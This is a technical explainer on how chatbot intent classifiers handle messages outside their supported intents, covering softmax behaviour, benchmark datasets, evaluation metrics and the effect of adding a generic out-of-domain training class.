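# Out-of-domain messages in chatbot intent classifiers, and the effect of adding a generic out-of-domain class

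## What an intent classifier does and what falls outside it

A task-oriented chatbot carries out a fixed set of jobs through conversation, such as reporting an account balance, ordering a replacement card or moving money to savings. Each job corresponds to an intent, a type of request that the developers support and label, for example as "check balance". The intent classifier assigns one of these labels to each user message. Developers train it on example messages for each intent. Google (with Dialogflow) and Amazon (with Lex) both offer tools for building these chatbots.

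Users don't see the list of labels, so they may ask a bank's chatbot about football, or about a banking service it has no script for. The classifier usually picks one of its labels anyway. A common remedy is to add an out-of-domain label to the training data, using unrelated text such as encyclopedia sentences as examples. Whether this works depends a good deal on the type of unsupported message and the evaluation method.

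### From message to reply

When a customer types "What is my bank balance?", the text first passes through an encoder, a neural network that turns a message into a list of numbers (a vector). Messages with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. Developers usually take an encoder already trained on a large body of general text, such as BERT, and adapt it to their own messages. *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* (Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) uses a vector $h$ of 768 numbers.

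A final layer then computes one raw score per intent. With $K$ intents the scores are $z = Wh + b$, where training sets the values of $W$ and $b$. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

A toy bot with three intents might give the balance question raw scores of 4 for "check balance", 1 for "lost card" and 0 for "transfer". Softmax converts these scores to probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The classifier outputs the intent with the highest probability, and the chatbot runs that intent's script, which here looks up and displays the balance.

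The probabilities always sum to one over the supported intents, with no share reserved for "none of these". A message on any subject therefore gets a distribution over the same three labels, and one of them has the highest probability unless there is a tie.

Many systems therefore set a minimum score, called a threshold. If the top probability is below it, the bot treats the message as out-of-scope and responds with a fallback, such as a stock apology or a transfer to a human agent. NICE CXone's *Intents in Agent Builder*, the manual of a commercial chatbot platform, describes a setting for such a threshold.

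Real systems use different components in the same order. Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders*, froze the encoder and trained only a small network on top of it, which took minutes on a laptop. Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, describe a commercial classifier that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day. It uses DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT, because users won't wait long for a reply.

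### Three kinds of out-of-scope message

The question "how are my sports teams doing" is an out-of-domain message for a banking bot because it has nothing to do with banking. The example comes from *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* by Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), who point out that such queries are inevitable because most users have only a partial idea of what a system can do.

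"What about my mental balance?" is harder. Taware, Varat and colleagues (2021), in *ShufText*, give it as a message to a banking chatbot, which responds with options for finding one's account balance. The message uses a typical word of a supported intent in another sense, so it counts here as a keyword-sharing message. (Strictly it is off-topic too. The shared word is what sets it apart from the sports question.)

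The third kind is an unseen intent, which is a request in the bot's own domain that has no label and no training examples. A customer might ask a banking bot about the limit on topping up an account when the developers have written scripts only for balances and lost cards. If developers foresee such a request, they can train the classifier to recognize it. The NICE CXone manual suggests creating an intent for a task that the bot can't yet do, adding examples of it, and attaching a reply that tells people where to go instead. The manual calls this an "out-of-scope intent", although the classifier handles it exactly like any supported one.

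Besides these three, *GOLD* (2021) lists incoherent speech and "dialogue breakdown", where a message makes sense in general but not at that point in the conversation. The discussion below covers only coherent messages, considered individually.

Papers use "out-of-domain" and "out-of-scope" inconsistently. *Enhancing the Generalization for Intent Classification and Out-of-Domain Detection in SLU* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) calls every unsupported message "out-of-domain", whatever its topic. The abstract of *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (2023) switches between the two terms from one sentence to the next. Other papers, such as *DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025), write of "unknown", "open" or "open-set" intents, and *DROID* also uses "out-of-scope". Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues are among the few to distinguish out-of-domain messages from what they call in-domain out-of-scope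 ones. From here on, "out-of-scope" covers every message that belongs to no supported intent, and "out-of-domain" covers only those on an unrelated topic, although a paper with "out-of-domain" in its title may well be about unseen intents.

### Keeping score

Suppose testers send a bot 100 messages, of which 80 are in-scope and 20 out-of-scope, and get these results (the numbers are invented):

| Message is really | Given the correct intent | Given a wrong intent | Treated as out-of-scope | Total |
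|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-scope | 70 | 4 | 6 | 80 |
| Out-of-scope | – | 8 | 12 | 20 |

In-scope accuracy is the share of in-scope messages that get their correct intent, here 70/80, or 87.5%. The ten errors are the six messages that the bot rejected as out-of-scope and the four that it assigned the wrong intent. Out-of-scope recall is the share of out-of-scope messages that the bot recognises as such, here 12/20, or 60%. Out-of-scope precision is the share of messages treated as out-of-scope that really were, here 12/18, or 67%.

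Larson and colleagues report in-scope accuracy and out-of-scope recall but not precision. They argue that a missed out-of-scope message gets a completely wrong response, while a wrongly rejected customer sees a fallback reply and can try again. Leaving out precision seems reasonable if one reads the two numbers together, because wrong rejections lower in-scope accuracy, and a bot that rejects every message would score zero on it despite perfect recall.

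Another drawback of precision is that it depends on the mix of messages. If the same bot receives 80 out-of-scope messages instead of 20, it recognises 48 of them and still wrongly rejects six customers, so its precision rises to 48/54, or 89%, even though the bot has not improved. Mixes differ widely between test sets. Zaera and colleagues note that about 68% of the test messages in one of theirs, from an online gaming company's chatbot, are out-of-scope. The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (0.63 for the table above), has the same problem.

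Two further measures assess the classifier's score without requiring a choice of threshold. The first is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Shen and colleagues treat in-scope as the positive class, so the curve plots the share of in-scope messages that pass the threshold against the share of out-of-scope messages that pass it, for every possible threshold. The area is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen in-scope message scores higher than a randomly chosen out-of-scope one.

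The second, FPR95, is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. It is the share of out-of-scope messages that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of in-scope messages pass. In the example, 76 of the 80 in-scope messages would have to pass. If 5 of the 20 out-of-scope messages also passed, FPR95 would be 25%.

When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on CLINC150, a test set described below, and used its top probability as the score, AUROC was about 95% and FPR95 about 22%. The AUROC suggests a nearly solved problem, but the FPR95 means that more than one in five out-of-scope messages still reaches a script. Neither measure reflects whether the messages that pass get the right intent, so the four misrouted customers in the table could count as successes. FPR95 also means something different if a paper treats out-of-scope as the positive class, while AUROC stays the same.

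### CLINC150 and BANKING77

Most of the evidence comes from two collections of short English messages. Larson and colleagues at the company Clinc built the first, which others later named CLINC150. It has 22,500 in-scope queries, covering 150 intents in ten domains that include banking, travel, cooking and small talk, and 1,200 out-of-scope queries. Clinc's download page for the data, *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, lists 100 training, 20 validation and 30 test queries for each intent, and 100, 100 and 1,000 out-of-scope queries for the same three splits.

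Crowd workers wrote all the queries, at $0.20 a task, by rephrasing sample queries or responding to a scenario, such as needing to book a flight. They wrote some of the out-of-scope queries by accident, when a query meant for one of the 150 intents fitted none of them. The rest came from prompts on topics that the team found on Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere, with at most four queries from any one prompt so that no topic would dominate. Only about 69% of what workers wrote for these prompts was out-of-scope, and the team had to know all 150 intents well to remove the rest. That work is one reason people look for easier sources of negative examples. No classifier in the 2019 tests recognised more than 66% of the out-of-scope queries.

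Larson and colleagues describe CLINC150's out-of-scope queries as similar to the supported intents in style and often in topic. That seems right for an assistant with 150 skills. For example, "Create a contact labeled mom" is not far from the supported request to send mom a text. The description fits a bot with a narrower job much less well. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues checked 100 of the queries against CLINC150's banking and credit card domains, and found that four concerned banking and none concerned credit cards. So a banking bot's good results on these queries mostly show that it can spot out-of-domain messages.

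BANKING77, from Casanueva and colleagues at the company PolyAI, covers only banking, with 13,083 customer service queries sorted into 77 intents. The messages are longer than those in CLINC150 (12 words on average, against 8), and some intents partly overlap. "Could you assist me in finding my lost card?" and "I found my lost card. Am I still able to use it?" belong to different intents, though they share the key words "lost card". A top-up that failed and one that went through but was later reversed are also separate intents. BANKING77 contains no out-of-scope messages, so anyone who wants to test rejection on it has to create some.

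### Hiding intents to imitate unknown ones

The usual way to make out-of-domain test messages is the held-out-intent protocol. Shu, Xu and Liu (2017), in *DOC*, adopted it from earlier work by Fei and Liu and applied it to newsgroup posts and product reviews. They picked a quarter, half or three quarters of the classes at random, trained only on those, and tested on all the classes. A message from a hidden class counted as correctly classified only if the classifier rejected it. They repeated the draw ten times and averaged the results.

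*Deep Unknown Intent Detection with Margin Loss* (Lin and Xu, 2019) applied the method to chatbot intents. *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary* (Zhang, Xu and Lin, 2020) used it on BANKING77 and CLINC150 with the same three proportions, and *Beyond the Known* (2024) uses those proportions for large language models. On BANKING77, the 25% setting leaves about 19 known intents and merges the other 58 into a single "open" class for testing.

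Results under this protocol need careful reading, partly because the share of unknown messages changes with the setting. BANKING77's test set has 40 queries per intent, so roughly three quarters of the test messages are unknown in the 25% setting and only one quarter in the 75% setting. This change alone tends to lower F1 on the open class. On ATIS, a set of flight enquiries, Lin and Xu's best method fell on this score from 69.6 with a quarter of the intents known to 39.6 with three quarters known. They attribute the fall to the similarity of the intents, which all concern air travel. The changing mix probably contributed, but it can't fully explain the fall, because the same method's score barely changed (79.2 to 78.8) on SNIPS, whose seven intents come from different domains.

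Averages can also hide differences in how well methods detect out-of-domain messages. Many of these papers report macro-F1, which averages the F1 of each class with equal weight. With 58 known intents and one open class, the open class has a weight of 1/59. In the 75% setting on BANKING77, Zhang, Xu and Lin's method beats a plain probability threshold of 0.5 by 27 points on the open class (66.5 against 39.2), but by only 2.4 points over all classes (86.0 against 83.6).

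Researchers disagree about whether hidden intents are good stand-ins for the out-of-scope messages users really send. Larson and colleagues think they are not, because hidden classes are few, each is coherent, and they differ substantially from the remaining classes, whereas real out-of-scope queries vary widely. That objection is reasonable for a collection with many domains. In BANKING77 the problem is nearly the opposite, because a hidden intent may overlap so closely with a known one that a person could reasonably file the message under either, and the protocol still marks the classifier wrong for choosing the known one.

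Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues combined the two sources by hiding 27 of BANKING77's 77 intents and adding CLINC150's out-of-scope queries. The resulting test has 2,000 in-scope messages, 1,080 from unseen intents and 1,000 that are out-of-domain, so the same classifier can be measured on each kind separately. No such set exists for messages that share keywords with in-scope ones, such as "What about my mental balance?" Neither Larson's team nor Casanueva's looked for such messages, so any in these data are there by accident.

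## Why off-topic messages are assigned to known intents

Off-topic messages are assigned to known intents for two main reasons. First, the softmax function discards the information that would show whether any intent fits. Second, developers usually train the classifier only on in-scope messages, so it learns which words distinguish the intents from one another, and those words also appear in off-topic messages.

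### Softmax depends only on the gaps between scores

Take the toy bot with the intents "check balance", "lost card" and "transfer", and give it two messages. The first gets raw scores of 6, 3 and 3, so the probability of "check balance" is

$$\frac{e^{6}}{e^{6}+e^{3}+e^{3}} = \frac{403.4}{443.6} = 0.91$$

The second gets 1, −2 and −2:

$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+e^{-2}+e^{-2}} = \frac{2.718}{2.989} = 0.91$$

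The second message has little evidence for any intent, yet the bot is exactly as confident about it as about the first.

The second set of scores is the first with 5 subtracted from each. A constant $a$ added to every score always cancels, because $e^{z+a} = e^{z}e^{a}$ and the factor $e^{a}$ then appears in both the numerator and the denominator. (*Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters* (2024) gives the proof in full.) Dividing through by the top intent's term shows what is left:

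$$p_{\text{top}} = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j \neq \text{top}} e^{-(z_{\text{top}}-z_j)}}$$

The top intent's softmax probability depends only on the gaps between its score and those of its rivals. With three intents, a lead of 3 over each rival gives a probability of 0.91. With 77 intents, the same lead gives only 0.21, and the top intent needs a lead of about 6.6 to reach 0.91. A top probability of 0.9 therefore requires a larger lead in a bot with many intents than in one with few.

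Because the probabilities must sum to one, evidence against one intent also counts as evidence for the others. Someone who asks about football is not reporting a lost card. If the classifier lowers the "lost card" score for that reason, the probabilities of "check balance" and "transfer" go up, although the message has nothing to do with either. This is harmless for in-scope messages, where the bot only has to find the best fit, but it causes trouble when no intent fits.

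*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example from image recognition. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, gave a top probability of 0.99 for a picture from SVHN, a collection of house numbers, and 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. The logarithm of the sum $\sum_i e^{z_i}$, which keeps the overall level of the scores, was 7.11 for the house number and 11.19 for the photograph. (For the two toy messages it is 1.09 and 6.09.) Liu and colleagues chose this single pair of images as an illustration, but the arithmetic is the same for text.

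Training doesn't fix this problem. The usual loss for a message whose correct intent is $y$ is $-\log p_y$, which depends on the same gaps. Liu and colleagues write out the update for a single example: the correct score goes up in proportion to $1-p_y$, and every other score goes down in proportion to its own probability. For a balance question with probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, the update pushes "check balance" up by 0.064 and the other two intents down by 0.047 and 0.017. Each step therefore widens the gaps on in-scope messages, and no step is computed from an off-topic message such as a football question. Two classifiers could have the same training loss even if one gave a football question 0.99 for "transfer" and the other gave it a third for each intent.

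### Training rewards the words that separate intents

Suppose that "balance" occurs in nearly all the training messages for "check balance" and in almost none of the others. A classifier can then label most of them correctly by putting a large weight on this one word. The label in the training data never depends on whose balance it is or what kind, so learning these distinctions would not improve the classifier's accuracy on that data.

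Suppose a simple word-counting classifier with three intents has learned to add 4 to the "check balance" score whenever "balance" appears. The message "What about my mental balance?" then gets scores of 4, 0 and 0, which gives "check balance" a probability of 0.96. The word "mental" has no weight because it never occurred in training. BERT has an advantage because its general training text included "mental", and it represents the phrase differently from "bank balance". But unless some training message uses "balance" in another sense under another label, fine-tuning doesn't teach it to use that difference when choosing an intent.

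Even a rare word can have this effect. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) describes a sentiment classifier for reviews whose training data paired certain actors' names with positive or negative reviews. When 1% of the training data contained such a name, the classifier misclassified every test review whose sentiment was the opposite of the one paired with the name. Names in 0.1% of the data still had a significant effect. A word like "balance" appears far more often than that in a banking bot's training messages.

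The best-known test of keyword reliance is ShufText, which Taware and colleagues published in 2021. They took the test sentences that a trained classifier had labelled correctly, shuffled the words in each one, and counted how often the classifier still gave the original label. For example, "When did Hawaii become a state" becomes "Hawaii state a When did become".

The experiments used four models and two datasets. A convolutional network (CNN) and a recurrent network (LSTM) learned only from the task's own training data, while ULMFiT and the large version of BERT had first learned from general text. The SST-2 dataset contains sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. TREC-6 contains questions sorted into six types by the kind of answer expected, such as a place or a number.

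| Model | SST-2: accuracy on normal sentences | SST-2: shuffled sentences that kept their label | TREC-6: accuracy on normal sentences | TREC-6: shuffled sentences that kept their label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 79% | 93% | 85% | 86% |
| LSTM | 80% | 92% | 83% | 94% |
| ULMFiT | 86% | 83% | 93% | 71% |
| BERT | 93% | 83% | 95% | 67% |

Pre-training evidently helps, but even BERT gave two thirds or more of the scrambled sentences their old label.

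SST-2 has only two classes, so guessing would preserve about half of the labels. Keeping the label also isn't always a mistake. Most people could tell that the scrambled Hawaii question asks for a date, and Taware and colleagues concede that the original label is the closest one available. They find the confidence more telling, because the median probability for shuffled sentences was still above 0.85 in most cases. The datasets contain review sentences and trivia-style questions, not chatbot logs, so these percentages don't carry over to intents.

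The same team's follow-up is, I think it fair to say, more informative about the cause.

When trained with the shuffled sentences as an additional class, BERT recognised 98% of new shuffled sentences on SST-2 and 95% on TREC-6, with almost no loss on normal ones. The LSTM recognised only 33% and 28%. So BERT can learn to use word order when the training data requires it, which ordinary intent data rarely does. Adding a class of Wikipedia sentences instead did not stop BERT from labelling shuffled sentences as before. Shared keywords can't explain every confusion, though. When Zhang and colleagues masked the words that similar intents shared, most of the mix-ups between those intents remained.

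### HINT3: first messages to three live chatbots

For *HINT3*, Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2020) at Jio Haptik, a company that builds chatbots, collected the first messages that users sent to three live bots over 15 days. Annotators gave each message an intent or marked it as out-of-scope. Domain experts wrote the training messages after studying past user queries, and tried to write as users would. They wrote no out-of-scope examples, on the grounds that the range of possible ones is endless.

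| Chatbot | Intents | Training messages | In-scope test messages | Out-of-scope test messages | Out-of-scope share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFMattress (mattresses) | 21 | 328 | 231 | 166 | 42% |
| Curekart (fitness supplements) | 28 | 600 | 452 | 539 | 54% |
| Powerplay11 (online gaming) | 59 | 471 | 275 | 708 | 72% |

The shares are calculated from the message counts, which for Powerplay11 (708 out of 983) give slightly more than the 68% that Zaera and colleagues report for the same test set. The shares are much higher than in CLINC150, where 1,000 of the 5,500 test queries are out-of-scope, but they don't mean that half of users talk about something unrelated. The annotators marked every message in a non-Latin script or a mixture of languages as out-of-scope. Many other out-of-scope messages were about the company's own business, such as whether a diabetic can take a supplement.

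Arora and colleagues tested four commercial or open bot-building platforms (Google's Dialogflow, Microsoft's LUIS, Rasa and their own Haptik) and a fine-tuned BERT. They reported results at nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, so the best figures assume that a developer chose the threshold with hindsight. The best overall accuracy was in the low 70s on all three bots. For Powerplay11, this is about the same as the 72% that a bot would score by rejecting every message. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for such a bot and 1 for a perfect one, peaked at between 0.4 and 0.6 across the three.

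Even with the threshold at 0.1, where the systems reject very little, the best in-scope accuracy was 73.5% on SOFMattress, 84.0% on Curekart and 66.5% on Powerplay11. The same kinds of systems score above 90% on CLINC150. Part of the shortfall comes from the labels. Annotators agreed on only 73% to 80% of the messages, mainly because some intents overlapped, and domain experts settled the rest.

Individual mistakes show the keyword problem more directly. Two customers of the mattress company asked "How will u deliver with this LockDown in place ?" and "Covid19 how can you deliver". All four platforms assigned both messages to the intent for checking a pincode (an Indian postal code), whose training examples include "Do you deliver to my pincode". No intent covered deliveries during a lockdown, so both messages should have been classified as out-of-scope. They express unseen intents rather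 than being off-topic, and a reply about delivery areas is somewhat relevant but doesn't answer the question.

The platforms misclassified some in-scope messages in a similar way. Three platforms assigned "Trail option are there", a misspelt question about the 100-night trial, to the cash-on-delivery intent, and the fourth assigned it to the intent for paying in instalments. Sample training messages for both intents contain the word "option".

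Arora and colleagues also retrained every system on a smaller training set, made with an automatic filter meant to remove messages with the same meaning as one already kept. They argue that a system that understood the messages would lose almost no accuracy. BERT's in-scope accuracy fell from 73.5% to 57.1% on SOFMattress, but only from 83.6% to 82.3% on Curekart. Their argument depends on the filter having removed only true duplicates, which is doubtful for SOFMattress, where the training set shrank from 328 messages to 180.

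Later in 2020, Qi, Pan and colleagues repeated the in-scope part of the test with IBM's own product, Watson Assistant, in *Benchmarking Commercial Intent Detection Services with Practice-Driven Evaluations*. Its newer version averaged 73.8% over HINT3's three bots, against 95.7% on CLINC150. Training set size explains some of the gap, since CLINC150 has 100 training examples per intent and HINT3 averages between 8 and 21. But Watson Assistant still reached 83.6% on CLINC150 with only five examples per intent, so messages from real users seem to be harder in themselves.

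### Deployed bots since then

ShufText and HINT3 tested systems that are now five or six years old, but the problem persists in more recent tests on real traffic. *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (Arora, Jain and Merugu, 2024) tested a fine-tuned sentence encoder as a baseline on two sets of messages from a deployed Amazon shopping assistant. The encoder recognised 59% of the out-of-scope messages in one set and 2 of 91 (2%) in the other.

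This encoder's final layer had no softmax and gave each intent an independent score between 0 and 1, so every score could have been low at once. The scores weren't low enough, which suggests that the sum-to-one rule is only part of the explanation. The 2% probably overstates the failure, though, because it comes from the setting with the best overall F1 score. Only a tenth of the messages in that set were out-of-scope, so accepting most of them lowered F1 only slightly.

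The researchers then made extra out-of-scope training examples by deleting the keywords from in-scope messages or replacing them with random strings, to keep the encoder from relying on sentence patterns. Recall rose from 59% to 84% on the first set and from 2% to 15% on the second, but fell from 80% to 67% on Powerplay11.

In 2025 Zaera and colleagues ran tests on 6,492 real messages that they had taken from their company's deployed system and labelled with 42 intents. The system's DistilBERT classifier is not trained to recognise out-of-scope messages, so on its own it assigns all of them to known intents. Even when a fine-tuned language model checked every prediction, the combination recognised only 70% of the out-of-scope messages, and about half of the messages it rejected were in scope.

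### Models that receive the list of intents with each message

A new kind of classifier, the typed decision model, came on the market in September 2026. A developer sends it a text, a question and a list of possible answers, and it returns a probability for each answer. It needs no training on the company's messages, so it avoids the biases that a classifier learns from a small training set.

The best typed decision models are clearly better than earlier classifiers at messages that can't be classified by keywords alone. Weisser and Lukassen (2026), in *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots*, tested them on messages from customers who might be leaving a company. The label depends on which company the customer is leaving. For example, "I want to switch from Swisscom to Salt" is a loss for Swisscom and a gain for Salt. On 81 such test cases, a classifier trained on word counts was right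 60% of the time, and one trained on sentence embeddings was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. The six best typed decision models got 98% or 99%, and the language model GPT-6.2 Sol got 94%. The messages were written by crowd workers and have been public since 2018, so some of the models may have been trained on them.

Tuning a model for quick decisions may bring back some of its reliance on surface wording. Mammoth-1, a typed decision model built from the language model Qwen3.5-27B, got 77% of the same cases right, while Qwen3.5-27B got 96%.

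Typed decision models still choose from a closed list of answers. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) defines them as models that spread their probability over exactly the options in the request, so when the right intent is missing from the list, they spread it over the wrong ones. Developers can add a "none of these" option, but the models often fail to choose it. *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) reports a test on 300 in-scope queries from CLINC150, each with a list of five wrong intents and a "none" option. Jev, the first typed decision model on the market, picked a wrong intent 36% of the time. A competing model, Laya, did so 14% of the time, but it also answered "none" to 28% of the queries when the right intent was on the list.

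*Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN, 2026) reports a much worse failure on data from Dialpad, a contact-centre software company. Of 762 customer requests, 144 matched none of the available intents. Eight of the nine typed decision models recognised between 6% and 27% of these. Jev recognised 21.5%, although it was right on 92% of the requests that did match an intent. In 12 of the 14 mistakes it made with a probability of at least 0.9, it assigned an intent to a request that had none. The requests were synthetic, so the rates may differ on live traffic. The ninth model, Google's Gemini-Decision-1, recognised 87%, so a model of this type can learn to identify requests that match no intent.

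## The case for adding a generic out-of-domain class

A classifier that must divide all its probability among the supported intents cannot label a message as none of them. One remedy is to collect text unrelated to the chatbot's business, give it all a single new label, and train the classifier on $K+1$ labels instead of $K$. When the classifier predicts the new label, the bot sends a fallback reply instead of running a script. The extra label is a catch-all class, and it is a generic class if its examples are unrelated text, such as encyclopedia sentences.

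Taware and colleagues describe the method as common in chatbot-like applications, and the low cost is probably the main reason. Nobody has to write the examples, and checking them is far easier than it was for CLINC150's out-of-scope queries, because an encyclopedia sentence about a volcano is very unlikely to be a request for a bank balance. Running costs hardly change either, because the classifier only gains one more output, and nobody has to maintain a second model or choose a threshold. (Larson and colleagues had already compared an extra class with thresholds on CLINC150 in 2019, but with queries that crowd workers had written.)

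### Choosing the text

The choice of generic text matters because a classifier will use any difference between that text and the real messages to tell them apart. Taware and colleagues took their sentences from English Wikipedia and checked by hand that the articles didn't overlap in subject with their two datasets, SST-2 (film reviews) and TREC-6 (questions sorted by type). For a banking bot, the same check would mean leaving out articles about accounts, cards and loans.

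They then kept only sentences whose length fell within the interquartile range (the middle half) of the lengths in the original training data. Without this step, a classifier could learn that long text is off-topic. It would correctly reject encyclopedia sentences but still accept "how are my sports teams doing", which is as short as a typical banking query.

Finally, they took as many generic sentences as the average class contained, about 3,460 for SST-2 and about 910 for TREC-6. The generic sentences therefore made up a third of the enlarged training set for SST-2, which has two classes, and a seventh for TREC-6, which has six.

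### What the extra score changes

Call the catch-all's raw score $z_0$. The softmax function now divides by a sum that includes it:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_0}+\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the toy banking bot always gives the catch-all class a score of 2.5. The table shows the result for the strong and weak messages from the earlier softmax example, and for "What about my mental balance?", which the word-counting classifier scored at 4, 0 and 0.

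| Message | Scores for the three intents | "Check balance" without a catch-all | "Check balance" with a catch-all | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong match | 6, 3, 3 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Weak match | 1, −2, −2 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| "What about my mental balance?" | 4, 0, 0 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.18 |

Without the out-of-domain class, the strong and weak messages looked identical. With it, the strong message keeps its intent and the weak one goes to the fallback. The keyword-sharing message still behaves like a strong match because the word "balance" gives it a high score for "check balance", so the bot still offers to look up an account.

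The reason for the improvement is clearer if the catch-all's probability is written in terms of $L = \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, the overall level of the intent scores:

$$p_0 = \frac{1}{1+e^{L-z_0}}$$

$L$ is 6.09 for the strong message and 1.09 for the weak one. The catch-all class makes this difference affect the classifier's output again, because the intents' scores are compared with a fixed score.

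With a constant $z_0$, the classifier picks the catch-all whenever no intent scores above 2.5, so the catch-all acts as a threshold on the highest raw score. A trained catch-all can do better because it has its own weights, so its score varies with the message. Training also now includes off-topic text. If the weak message were a generic example, the update would raise the catch-all's score by 0.20 and lower the "check balance" score by 0.18. Without the extra class, no update lowers all the intent scores together.

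A trained catch-all class could in principle also handle the mental balance question. It would need a score above 4, which it might reach if the word "mental" appeared often enough in the generic text. The classifier would learn more from sentences that use "balance" in another sense, such as one about the balance of power, but developers tend to throw these out when they check for overlap. Taware and colleagues describe their generic sentences as free of the domain's keywords, so a classifier would not learn from them that a keyword can appear in an out-of-domain message.

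A linear final layer also limits which messages the catch-all class can cover. The catch-all scores higher than intent $i$ wherever $(w_0-w_i)\cdot h + b_0 - b_i > 0$, where $h$ is the message's vector. If two vectors satisfy this inequality, so does every point on the line between them. So if a football question and a recipe request are both assigned to the catch-all, any message whose vector lies directly between theirs is too. Unrelated texts share no meaning, and their vectors may well surround those of the intents, in which case a single class can't cover them all without also covering the intents. Fine-tuning the encoder avoids this by moving the generic examples closer together, but it reliably moves other text only if the encoder already treats that text as similar to those examples.

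### ShufText's test with Wikipedia sentences

Taware and colleagues trained their four models on the enlarged data and tested them on the normal test sentences, new Wikipedia sentences, and shuffled test sentences. In the table, "before" means without the generic class and "after" means with it.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy on the original classes, before → after | Wikipedia sentences recognised | Shuffled sentences that kept their label, before → after |
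|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, CNN | 79% → 78% | 87% | 93% → 94% |
| SST-2, LSTM | 80% → 77% | 92% | 92% → 92% |
| SST-2, ULMFiT | 86% → 83% | 98% | 83% → 83% |
| SST-2, BERT | 93% → 91% | 99% | 83% → 84% |
| TREC-6, CNN | 85% → 86% | 74% | 86% → 88% |
| TREC-6, LSTM | 83% → 82% | 87% | 94% → 73% |
| TREC-6, ULMFiT | 93% → 94% | 98% | 71% → 69% |
| TREC-6, BERT | 95% → 96% | 98% | 67% → 87% |

Taware and colleagues conclude that the generic class doesn't harm classification of the original sentences, that all the models can recognize generic sentences, and that the class makes no difference to shuffled sentences. They explain that generic sentences lack the keywords that mark the original classes, while shuffled sentences keep all of them.

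The explanation fits the toy example, and the results broadly support it. The conclusion about accuracy is well supported on TREC-6, where the changes affect at most seven of the 500 test questions. It is slightly too favourable on SST-2, where all four models lost accuracy and ULMFiT lost 3.1 points, or about 56 of 1,821 sentences. Taware and colleagues also describe simple and pre-trained models as equally capable of recognising generic sentences, which is hard to reconcile with the CNN missing 26% of them on TREC-6 when BERT missed 2%.

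A more serious problem is that the test sentences, though different from the training sentences, also come from Wikipedia and have their lengths matched in the same way. Every in-scope example in TREC-6 is a question, whereas encyclopedia sentences are nearly all statements. A model could score almost perfectly by checking for a question word, and it would then accept a question about football as readily as before. SST-2 allows a similar shortcut, since film reviews express opinions and encyclopedias mostly don't. A score of 98% or 99% therefore shows that BERT can recognise more of the text it was trained to reject. The experiment includes no off-topic messages from real users, which are a different kind of text, and no unseen intents, because every class in the test also appears in the training data.

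The claim about shuffled sentences also needs a qualification, because two of the eight results changed a lot. With the generic class added, the share of shuffled TREC-6 questions that kept their label rose from 67% to 87% for BERT and fell from 94% to 73% for the LSTM. Each change involves around 90 questions, too many to be explained by which questions happened to be in the test set. Ordinary variation between training runs may explain part of it, as the paper gives only one figure for each combination. Training against statements might also have made BERT rely more on question words, which survive shuffling. The generic class didn't make BERT more sensitive to word order.

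When the extra class contained shuffled sentences instead, ULMFiT recognised new shuffled sentences about as well as BERT did (98% on SST-2 and 92% on TREC-6). On SST-2, however, adding the class made the models without pre-training less accurate on normal sentences, with the LSTM falling from 80% to 68% and the CNN from 79% to 72%. What a model learns from a catch-all class evidently depends on the text in it, which is why there is interest in hard negatives.

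### What chatbot platforms recommend

Most large platforms offer a catch-all class, but their makers tend to recommend filling it with things users might say, and seldom suggest encyclopedia text.

Microsoft's Conversational Language Understanding, a cloud service for building intent classifiers, puts a None intent in every project, and developers can't delete or rename it. According to Microsoft's *None intent*, the service assigns a message to None if the best intent scores below a threshold that the developer sets, or if the message resembles examples that the developer has added to None. The service otherwise treats None like any other intent. It doesn't apply the threshold when it evaluates the project's test set, so the built-in evaluation doesn't show how many messages the threshold would send to None.

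Microsoft suggests filling the None intent with messages that don't matter to the project, such as greetings and yes-or-no answers, and messages that the classifier is likely to get wrong. In a flight booking project, the classifier could easily assign "I want to buy a book" to the flight-booking intent, so Microsoft advises adding it to the None intent, perhaps along with "I love reading books". A class of unrelated text does little to catch messages like these, which share keywords with an intent.

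Google gives almost the same advice for Dialogflow. In one version, Dialogflow CX, each new bot comes with a "default negative intent", which works alongside a score threshold. Google Cloud tells developers to add negative examples, such as "I'd like to buy a book about rooms" for a room booking bot. Google Cloud's *Default intents* repeats this example for the other version, Dialogflow ES, where the class is called a fallback intent. The Dialogflow ES training tool also lets developers queue messages from past conversations as negative examples.

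Such examples can have side effects. Google Cloud warns that adding "international calling" to stop the phrase from matching an international travel intent will also stop it from matching an intent about international calls. Developers should also review the list regularly, because a request that was out-of-scope last year may have its own intent now. Generic text is much safer, because a bank is unlikely ever to support questions about volcanoes.

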